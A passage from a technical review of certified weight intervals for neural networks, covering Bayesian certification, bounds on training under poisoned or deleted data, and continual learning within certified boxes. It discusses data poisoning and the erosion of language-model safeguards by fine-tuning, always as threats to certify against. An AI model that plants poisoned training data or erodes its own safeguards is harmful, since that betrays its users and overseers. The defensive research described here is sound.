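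| 1,000 | 0.0004% | 3.9 standard deviations |
| 100,000 | practically 0% | 4.9 standard deviations |

A box around a random draw contains even less of the posterior, because it is not centred on the mean. Wicker and colleagues write that the number of draws must grow with the square of the number of hidden neurons to keep the same accuracy. But for boxes of a fixed width in standard deviations, the product formula implies that the number of boxes needed grows exponentially with the number of weights. With 1,000 weights, covering 90% of the posterior takes at least 240,000 boxes of ±2.5 standard deviations.

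The practical alternative is a box that extends about five standard deviations or more from each weight's mean. The safety check must then hold even when every weight is that far off in the worst direction. IBP can prove this only if the posterior is narrow or the network's bounds are unusually tight.

### Results for Bayesian networks

In 2020, Wicker and colleagues tested IBP and linear relaxation bounds on the collision-avoidance network with 512 hidden neurons. For two properties that require a particular warning, IBP certified probabilities of 97.4% and 97.0%, and linear relaxation certified 98.0% and 98.7%. Linear relaxation took about five times as long. For two properties that forbid a warning, both methods certified 99.99%.

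In the MNIST tests, the pixels could vary by up to 0.025 for networks with one hidden layer, but only 0.001 for networks with two. With two hidden layers of 256 neurons, IBP certified a probability above 90% for more than half of 100 test images. With two layers of 512 neurons, the average certified probability was within 5% of an estimate from 500 random draws.

The 2023 experiments covered more data sets:

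| Task | Network | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 networks, each with one hidden layer of 125 neurons | 74% of 1.8 million input regions safe, 21% unsafe, 6% undecided |
| Handwritten digits | One hidden layer of 128 neurons | Correct on average for pixel changes up to 0.075 |
| Two kinds of traffic sign, robust training | Two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer | 53.8% of 250 images certified for pixel changes up to 2/255 |
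| Two kinds of traffic sign, ordinary training | Not specified | No tested image certified |

For collision avoidance, "safe" means a certified probability above 98%, and "unsafe" means one below 5%.

In the traffic-sign results, ordinary training gave 98% accuracy but no certificates. Robust training, which uses bounds on the outputs during training, made certificates possible but lowered accuracy to 72%.

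The results were also less precise for deeper and wider networks. On MNIST, Wicker and colleagues compared the largest input change they could certify as safe with the smallest they could certify as unsafe. The gap grew as they added neurons or layers, mostly because the unsafe limit rose sharply with depth. They attribute this to looser output bounds and to the difficulty of covering more weights with boxes.

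However, the published settings cannot produce some of these figures. The collision-avoidance experiments used five boxes of ±2.5 standard deviations for networks with about 5,000 weights. By the product formula, five such boxes have a total probability below 10⁻²⁶ wherever they are placed, so they cannot give a certified probability above 98%. The MNIST and traffic-sign experiments used similar settings for larger networks.

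Either the boxes were much wider than stated, or the program calculated their probabilities differently. One possible cause is that the 2020 algorithm merges overlapping boxes one dimension at a time, and a merged box can include networks that the safety check never covered. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the 2023 percentages for normal posteriors are not reliable as certificates. The 2020 figures for collision avoidance are possible under the formula only if the boxes extended at least about 3.2 standard deviations in each direction.

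The problem does not affect results from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which represents the posterior by a finite list of sampled networks. Each sampled network has its own probability, so the boxes can have a radius of zero. The certificate then covers only the sampled networks and does not use weight intervals.

### Enclosing every possible training run

Training data may contain wrong labels, records planted by an attacker or records that someone later asks to have removed. Retraining on every allowed version of the data is rarely feasible. Abstract Gradient Training, by Sosnin and colleagues, instead computes an interval for each weight that contains its value after training on any of these versions.

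The calculation follows stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights using the average gradient of the loss over a small batch of examples:

1. Start with intervals of zero width at the initial weights.
2. For each example in the batch, bound the network's outputs with IBP or interval CROWN.
3. Use interval arithmetic to bound the gradient for each weight, working backwards from the loss. The derivative of a ReLU is 0 if the neuron is always off, 1 if it is always on, and between 0 and 1 if it may switch.
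4. Combine the examples into a lower bound G_L and an upper bound G_U on the average gradient, allowing for up to n altered examples.
5. Update each weight's interval from [θ_L, θ_U] to [θ_L − αG_U, θ_U − αG_L], where α is the learning rate.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every batch.

The final intervals form a weight box, and the usual output bounds over this box show which predictions the altered data could change. The guarantee assumes that the initial weights, the order of the data and settings such as the learning rate stay the same.

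How step 4 combines the examples depends on the type of change:

- If up to n examples may be missing, the upper bound leaves out the n examples with the smallest gradient bounds and averages the rest. The lower bound leaves out the n largest.
- If an attacker may replace n examples with anything, a new example could have an arbitrarily large gradient. Training must therefore clip every gradient entry to between −κ and κ, so that each replacement adds at most κ to the sum.
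- If an attacker may change features or labels only by limited amounts, the method computes a second, wider gradient interval for each example and adds the n largest increases.

This step chooses the worst n examples separately for each weight, so it loses the dependence between the weights. Suppose a batch has two examples with gradients (1, −1) and (−1, 1) for two weights, and one example may be missing. The average gradient is always (1, −1), (−1, 1) or (0, 0), so its entries add up to zero. The interval calculation gives [−1, 1] for both weights, which also allows (1, 1). The method also assumes that n examples may change in every batch, even if the attacker can alter only n in the whole data set.

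### Why the intervals keep growing

Subtracting the two ends in step 5 gives a simple rule for the width of each weight's interval:

new width = old width + α(G_U − G_L).

The width can therefore never shrink, although real training often brings different starting points closer together. A one-parameter example shows the difference. Let the loss be (θ − y)² and the learning rate 0.1. The update is

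θ − 0.1 × 2(θ − y) = 0.8θ + 0.2y.

Each step multiplies the difference between two training runs with the same y by 0.8. Interval arithmetic on the left-hand side treats the two copies of θ as separate, so each step multiplies the interval's width by 1.2. After ten steps, the true difference has fallen to 11% of its initial size, while the interval is about six times as wide as at the start.

If altered data also add an uncertainty s at every step, the true width never exceeds 5s, while the interval width reaches about 45,000s after 50 steps. Rewriting the update as 0.8θ + 0.2y removes the problem in this example, but the gradient of a deep network depends on its weights in too complicated a way for such a simple fix.

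The direct effect of the altered examples is easier to control. With replacement, n examples contribute at most nκ/b in either direction to the average gradient of a batch of b examples. If n stays the same, making the batch ten times as large reduces this bound to a tenth.

Sosnin and colleagues' experiments are consistent with these calculations. On the household electricity data, larger batches gave tighter bounds, while wider and deeper networks gave looser ones. A higher learning rate sped up training but also made the guarantees worsen faster. They found that useful guarantees often require large batches or few passes through the data.

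The experiment with a ten-parameter classifier shows where the width of the bounds comes from. Besides the calculations over all 14 batches reported earlier, Sosnin and colleagues divided the training run into shorter windows, solving each as one problem but passing only a parameter box to the next.

| Batches per window | Exact formulation | Linear program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198.5 | 311.3 |
| 3 | 79.0 | 275.4 |
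| 5 | 52.2 | 243.7 |
| 7 | 65.1 | 228.5 |
| 14 | 15.3 | 207.7 |

Even solving each batch exactly gave a total width 13 times that of the exact result for the whole run. Passing on a box discards the relations between the parameters, which is the wrapping effect described earlier. It also discards which label was wrong, so each window may assume a different one. The increase from five to seven batches is probably due to the solver's one-hour limit per subproblem, because the exact solution to a longer window should not be looser.

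The data set had only 128 examples, so Sosnin and colleagues could also retrain the classifier with each label flipped in turn. Each endpoint of the exact parameter intervals matched a parameter value from one of these retrained classifiers. The certificates still did not cover some predictions that no single flip could change, because the final box contains combinations of parameters that no training run produces.

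### Larger networks and altered data

The largest published examples usually train only part of the network. For a classifier of retinal scans, Sosnin and colleagues first trained two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer on images that excluded the rarest disease. They then trained only the last layer on batches of 6,000 images, half of which showed that disease.

It took at least 600 wrong labels per batch to lower the certified accuracy to that of the original network, so the certificate showed that the extra training helped when fewer labels were wrong. When the attacker could change pixels instead of labels, about 500 images with pixel changes slightly above 0.02 were enough to lower it that far. These guarantees assume unaltered test images. When the attacker could change the test images, a pixel change of just 0.009 brought the certified accuracy below 50%, even with no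 altered training data.

Only the output layer's weights vary in this experiment, so IBP gives exact output ranges for the final weight box and an unaltered test image. Any overestimate therefore comes from the box itself, which may contain weights that no allowed version of the data could produce.

Sosnin and colleagues took a network that steers a car from camera images and kept its four convolutional layers fixed. They trained the fully connected layers, which have 100, 50 and 10 neurons before the output, on a video with difficult lighting. The certified limit on the average squared error rose with the number of labels that could be wrong, at a rate that depended strongly on how wrong each label could be.

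For household electricity use, a whole network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons was trained. The error bounds were useful even when all 10,000 examples in a batch could change by a limited amount.

Classification into many classes is harder because interval bounds on the usual loss function, cross-entropy, are loose. On MNIST, Sosnin and colleagues first reduced each image to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most. This does not affect the guarantee, because only the labels could be wrong and principal component analysis does not use them.

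In every test, Deep Partition Aggregation, which divides the training data among many separately trained models, gave stronger guarantees than Abstract Gradient Training. However, it used 3,000 models and took about 20 hours, while Abstract Gradient Training needed one model and a few seconds.

The same calculation can help a service handle requests to delete training records. If the intervals cover the removal of any n records and a prediction is the same throughout the weight box, retraining without those records would not change the prediction. The service could then keep giving that prediction until it had received more than n requests.

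It can also reduce the random noise that protects people's privacy. Differential privacy limits how much a prediction can reveal about any one person in the training data. A standard method adds enough noise to hide the largest change that one record could cause in any data set, which is 1 for a yes-or-no prediction.

If a certificate shows that replacing up to n records leaves a prediction unchanged, Sosnin and colleagues can use e^(−βn) in place of 1 when setting the scale of the noise, where β is at most one sixth of the privacy budget. A smaller budget means stronger privacy. For a budget of 2, the largest allowed β and n = 15, the value is e^(−5), or about 0.007, and the noise scale falls from 0.5 to about 0.02, although the new noise has heavier tails.

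In tests on synthetic data, retinal scans and film reviews, this method kept accuracy close to the noise-free level at privacy budgets up to ten times smaller than the standard method needed. It helps least for inputs near the decision boundary, where altering even a few records might change the prediction and the certificate fails.

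## Finding a range within which weights may safely be changed

Retraining a network on new data can make it worse at tasks it had already learned, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A certified weight box can rule this out in advance. Finding one reverses the calculation in the earlier sections, because the requirement is given (for example, at least 90% accuracy on the old task) and the box is unknown. A box that contains only the trained weights is safe if the trained network is, but it allows no updates, so the aim is to find the largest box in which every network meets the requirement.

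To keep the weights inside such a box, a program moves any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest end after each training step. For example, if a weight may lie between 0.29 and 0.31 and a training step changes it to 0.34, the program sets it to 0.31. This operation, called projection, works with any training algorithm and any new data. To protect several old tasks, the program keeps the weights within the overlap of their boxes, which is also a box.

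### InterContiNet

Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, introduced InterContiNet, which finds a smaller box for each new task inside the previous one. Training on each task has two phases:

1. Train the centres of the intervals with the ordinary loss, keeping every centre inside its previous interval.
2. Fix the centres, set each radius to the largest value that fits inside the previous interval, and then shrink the radii to reduce a worst-case loss.

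The worst-case loss combines the lower bound on the correct output with the upper bounds on all the others, both from IBP. Minimising it without a limit would shrink every radius to zero. The second phase therefore stops once the certified accuracy reaches a chosen share of the ordinary training accuracy. In one example, the network reached 95.3% on the first task, so a share of 95% guarantees at least 90.5% on that task throughout later training.

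The guarantees for old tasks still hold because every new box lies inside the old one, but the range in which the weights can change to learn new tasks can only shrink. If a weight's old interval is [0.2, 0.4] and its new centre is 0.35, the new interval can be no wider than [0.3, 0.4].

Wołczyk and colleagues divided the ten classes of each data set into five tasks of two classes and tested three settings. In the easiest, the program is given the task each image comes from. In the second, it is not given the task, but the network only has to choose between the same two outputs in every task. In the hardest, the network has to choose among all ten classes. The table gives average accuracy over all five tasks at the end of training.

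| Data set and network | Task known | Two shared outputs | All ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 400 neurons | 98.9% | 77.8% | 40.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, same network | 98.4% | 92.7% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network (AlexNet) | 72.6% | 69.5% | 19.1% |

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to important weights but gives no guarantees. On MNIST, it reached 97.0%, 76.9% and 18.9%. On CIFAR-10 with known tasks, a method that penalises changes to the outputs instead of the weights reached 93.0%, far above InterContiNet.

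The guarantees were also much weaker on CIFAR-10. The certified accuracy had to reach 80% or 90% of the training accuracy on MNIST, but only 10% of it on CIFAR-10. With two classes per task, random guessing is right half the time, so a guarantee at that level is worthless. On CIFAR-100, with five classes per task, the certified accuracy had to reach only 5% of the training accuracy, while guessing is right 20% of the time.

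Training was also hard to tune. The worst-case loss can be orders of magnitude larger than the ordinary loss, so Wołczyk and colleagues used separate learning rates for the centres and the radii. The rates for the radii include the extreme values mentioned earlier, and at the lowest, 10⁻²⁰, the radii barely move unless the gradients are enormous. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found in their own tests that InterContiNet's boxes tended to collapse.

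The method also excludes batch normalisation, a common layer type that rescales activations using running averages, because later training changes those averages unpredictably. The guarantees apply only to the training images, and the stopping rule estimates certified accuracy from only the last few batches.

### HINT and the dispute over its guarantee

InterContiNet has to control an interval for every weight. *HINT* (Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues, 2024) controls far fewer intervals by using a hypernetwork, a second network that produces the main network's weights from a short list of numbers called an embedding. Each task has its own embedding, which contains 24 to 72 numbers in most of the experiments. Each number has an interval, and IBP propagates these intervals through the hypernetwork to give a weight box for the main network.

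With known tasks, HINT reached 90.9% on CIFAR-10, against InterContiNet's 72.6%, and 79.2% on CIFAR-100, against 42.0%. HINT can also produce one set of weights for all tasks from the overlap of their embedding intervals, but these weights reached only about 15% on CIFAR-100.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues left HINT out of their comparison because they do not consider it strictly sound. Learning a new task changes the hypernetwork, so an old embedding produces a different weight box. HINT discourages this by penalising changes to the hypernetwork's outputs at the centre and the two ends of each old embedding interval, but the penalty sets no limit, so the outputs can still change.

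HINT's theorem assumes that the final hypernetwork still gives correct predictions throughout every old embedding interval, which is most of what a guarantee against forgetting would have to prove. Krukowski and colleagues write that the guarantee holds only while the penalty remains effective. In their test with 100 tasks, later training noticeably lowered accuracy on earlier ones.

For convolutional networks, HINT runs the main network only twice, once with all weights at their lower ends and once with all weights at their upper ends, and takes the range between the results. Krukowski and colleagues prove that this range lies inside the full interval range, so it can miss possible outputs. For example, if an output equals w₁ − w₂ and both weights lie between 0.9 and 1.1, both runs give 0, but the output can be anything from −0.2 to 0.2. HINT's CIFAR results use this shortcut, so they are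 measured accuracies without a certificate.

The criticism is therefore correct. Storing each old weight box and projecting the hypernetwork's output onto it would make the method sound, but would again require storing an interval for every weight.

### Searching for the largest box

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for a box after the network has been trained. They give each weight its own lower and upper bound and look for the largest box in which IBP, using midpoint-radius products, still certifies the required accuracy.

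The search uses soft accuracy, the average probability that the network assigns to the correct class, because accuracy itself changes in jumps and its gradient does not show which way to move the interval ends. For each example, the method computes a lower bound on this probability from the lower bound on the correct class's output and the upper bounds on the other outputs. The average of these bounds is a lower bound on soft accuracy, and it varies smoothly enough with the interval ends for gradient methods to work.

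The search combines size and accuracy in one expression,

L = size of the box + λ × (certified soft accuracy − required accuracy),

where λ is a penalty weight that is never negative. It alternates between two steps. One moves the interval ends to increase L. The other raises λ if the certified accuracy is too low and lowers it otherwise. The box therefore grows while there is accuracy to spare and shrinks when there is not. This is called primal-dual optimisation. (The published update formulas have both signs reversed for the expression as printed, which must be a misprint, because they would shrink the box.)

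A short derivation shows how the search divides the available room if size means volume. For narrow, centred intervals, the certified margin falls by roughly c₁ε₁ + c₂ε₂ + …, where εᵢ is the radius of weight i and cᵢ measures how strongly that radius widens the bounds. If the total fall may be at most B, the product of the p radii is largest when every weight uses an equal share:

εᵢ = B/(p cᵢ).

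The weights that widen the interval bounds most therefore get the narrowest intervals. In the earlier rough estimate for random weights, moving one layer closer to the input made the bounds nine times as wide. For hidden layers of equal size, each layer's weight intervals would then be a ninth as wide as those of the layer after it.

The earlier example with neurons a, p and q shows how this can restrict the wrong weight. Suppose the four later weights may each change by up to 0.1, and let α be the radius of the weight into a. IBP's lower bound on the margin is 0.1 − 2.02α, so it allows α to be just under 0.05. The true minimum is 0.1 − 0.4α, which is positive for α below 0.25. IBP therefore gives this weight the narrowest interval of the five, although its interval could safely be the widest.

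A larger box is not always more useful. In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that allowed the best accuracy on the next task came early. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues explain that the search widens the intervals of unimportant weights and leaves the important weights almost fixed. Their program therefore stops early and saves several boxes. During later training, it projects the new weights onto the saved box that is closest to them or gives the lowest loss on the new data.

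The search may end slightly outside the limit, and soft accuracy only stands in for the real requirement. A final check therefore counts the evaluation examples that IBP certifies as correct across the whole box. This count may be too low, partly because each example may have a different worst network, but it is never too high.

### From a sample to new examples

The final count covers only the examples in the evaluation set, while the requirement usually concerns all examples of the same kind. A box certified on a single test image could be very large and would guarantee almost nothing about other images. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore subtract a correction for sample size.

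Hoeffding's inequality gives this correction for independent examples with results between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − β, the true average is no lower than the sample average minus

√(ln(1/β)/(2N)),

where N is the number of examples. For instance, suppose that IBP certifies 920 of 1,000 held-out examples and that β is 0.01. The correction is √(4.605/2,000) = 0.048. With 99% confidence, every network in the box therefore has an accuracy of at least 92% − 4.8% = 87.2% on new examples. To guarantee 90%, IBP would have to certify about 95% of the sample. With 10,000 examples, the correction falls to 1.5 percentage points.

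Chebyshev's inequality, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also give, requires only an upper bound on the variance σ² of the results. Its correction is √(σ²/(Nβ)). Results between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, so the correction for the same 1,000 examples is 15.8 percentage points.

One correction covers all later updates, because whether IBP certifies an example depends on the box, not on the network later chosen from it. However, the evaluation examples must not be used to find the box. If a program computes ten boxes and may use any of them, it must also divide β by ten, which raises the correction in the example from 4.8 to 5.9 points. The guarantee holds only for new examples from the same source as the sample, so it does not cover a change in the old task's data.

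### Results on images

For MNIST, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional layers of eight channels each and one fully connected layer, and let all its weights vary. They again divided the digits into five tasks of two digits each. When the task was known, all methods learned new tasks and kept the old ones. In the two harder settings, average accuracy fell as the number of tasks grew. Their method remained competitive with methods that offer no guarantees, and it also certified a minimum accuracy.

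Keeping some old examples helped in the harder settings. The program can use them to compute a new box around the current weights, and the new box need not lie inside the old one. In the ten-class setting, with 15,000 stored examples, the method outperformed A-GEM, which also stores old data but gives no guarantee. The program computes each new box from 200 examples per task. A certificate based on only 200 examples would have a Hoeffding correction of 10.7 percentage points at 99% confidence.

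For CIFAR-10, they trained a whole ResNet18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, on the first task. They then fixed its convolutional layers and changed only the classifier on top, called the head. The certificates cover this head and assume that its input features stay the same. With two shared outputs, the method was consistently more accurate than the alternatives, although its certified minimum accuracy was below the accuracy they achieved. The ten-class setting was very hard for every method.

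Freezing some weights can make a box more useful, because a frozen weight adds no width of its own to the bounds and so lets the other weights vary more. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested this on two MNIST tasks in the ten-class setting. One version used look-ahead data, a small sample from the next task, to decide which weights to leave free. The other used only data from the current task and froze the weights that mattered most to that task.

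| Choice of frozen weights | Share frozen | Accuracy on the second task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.20 |
| Current task only | 5% | 0.39 |
| With look-ahead data | 50% | 0.35 to 0.37 |
| With look-ahead data | 82.5% | 0.73 |
| With look-ahead data | 95% | 0.05 to 0.07 |

By the equal-share formula, freezing 82.5% of the weights would make the remaining intervals about 5.7 times as wide. Freezing 95% leaves too few weights free to learn the new task. The results varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.18 even at the best setting. Using look-ahead data does not weaken the guarantee for the old task, but it requires knowing roughly what the next task will be.

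Training on two MNIST tasks took 43 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training and 70 seconds for InterContiNet. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report that the search for the box took 13 seconds, which is slightly less than half of the 27 seconds added to ordinary training, although they write that it accounts for most of the extra time.

### Certifying every critical state

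If a task has few enough possible inputs for a program to check them all, no sample correction is needed. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applied the same box search to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error which action to take in each state. It listed every state in which at least one action could lead directly to harm, and required the network's preferred action to be safe in all of them.

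The search again needs a smooth substitute, in this case the total probability of the safe actions. If a state has M safe actions and their total probability is above M/(M + 1), the preferred action must be safe. For example, if three safe actions have a total probability above 75%, at least one of them has a probability above 25%, while the unsafe actions together have less than 25%.

In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid without falling into holes, and the holes are in different places in the new task. After retraining, all methods solved the new task every time. On the old task, the agent's preferred action was still safe in 88% of the critical states after unrestricted training, 94% after EWC and 100% after SafeAdapt. On an eight-by-eight grid, SafeAdapt stayed at 100% but did slightly worse on the new task.

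Frozen Lake may be an unusually easy case, because the network receives an input that indicates the task. If this input is zero in the old task, the weights applied to it have no effect on that task and can change without limit. In a second game, which has no such input, SafeAdapt still kept every critical state safe and earned the same reward on the new task as unrestricted training. Both games are very small, and Anisimov and colleagues warn that IBP may give overly narrow boxes for larger networks.

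### Does the method extend to foundation models?

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues write that their method can in principle handle foundation models of any size, meaning models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. One of their motivations is that further training can erode a language model's safeguards. They suggest that a developer could certify a box and let customers adapt the model within it. Anyone with a copy of the weights could skip the projection, but comparing the new weights with the ends of the intervals would reveal this.

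Their experiments test a much smaller version of this idea. They used language models from five companies to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and trained a single linear layer to detect hate speech from the embeddings. They computed a box for that layer and then adapted the layer to five other hate-speech data sets, keeping the language models fixed throughout.

The certificates guaranteed a substantial minimum accuracy on the original data set. On the new data, the adapted layers sometimes did slightly worse than EWC, and sometimes as well or better. However, EWC always used embeddings from one particular model, so some of the differences may come from the embeddings. A similar experiment adapted a classifier of positive, neutral and negative reviews from English to other languages. It also gave useful guarantees, with accuracy comparable to EWC's.

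These results do not test whether IBP is tight enough for a large model, because interval bounds are always exact for a single linear layer with fixed inputs. A box around a deep model's own weights could allow its early layers almost no change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say that useful guarantees for large models require careful design, and that the certified ranges in their experiments, though conservative, were wide enough for practical updates.

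That answer holds for classifiers built on a fixed language model, a realistic use in content moderation. It does not yet extend to the model's safeguards, because changing a separate classifier cannot alter the text the model generates.

*InTAct* (Krukowski, Helm and colleagues, 2025) puts intervals around the activations that old data produce and penalises changes to a layer's output within those intervals. It applies the penalty only to the classifier layers on top of a large image model, because intervals passed through the whole model would again be too wide. Its bound covers one layer at a time, and the bound's strength depends on how small the penalty becomes during training.

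A more direct test of the claim about foundation models would be to put a box around the weights of some of a language model's own layers. The last layers would be the natural place to start, since fewer layers follow them to widen the intervals.
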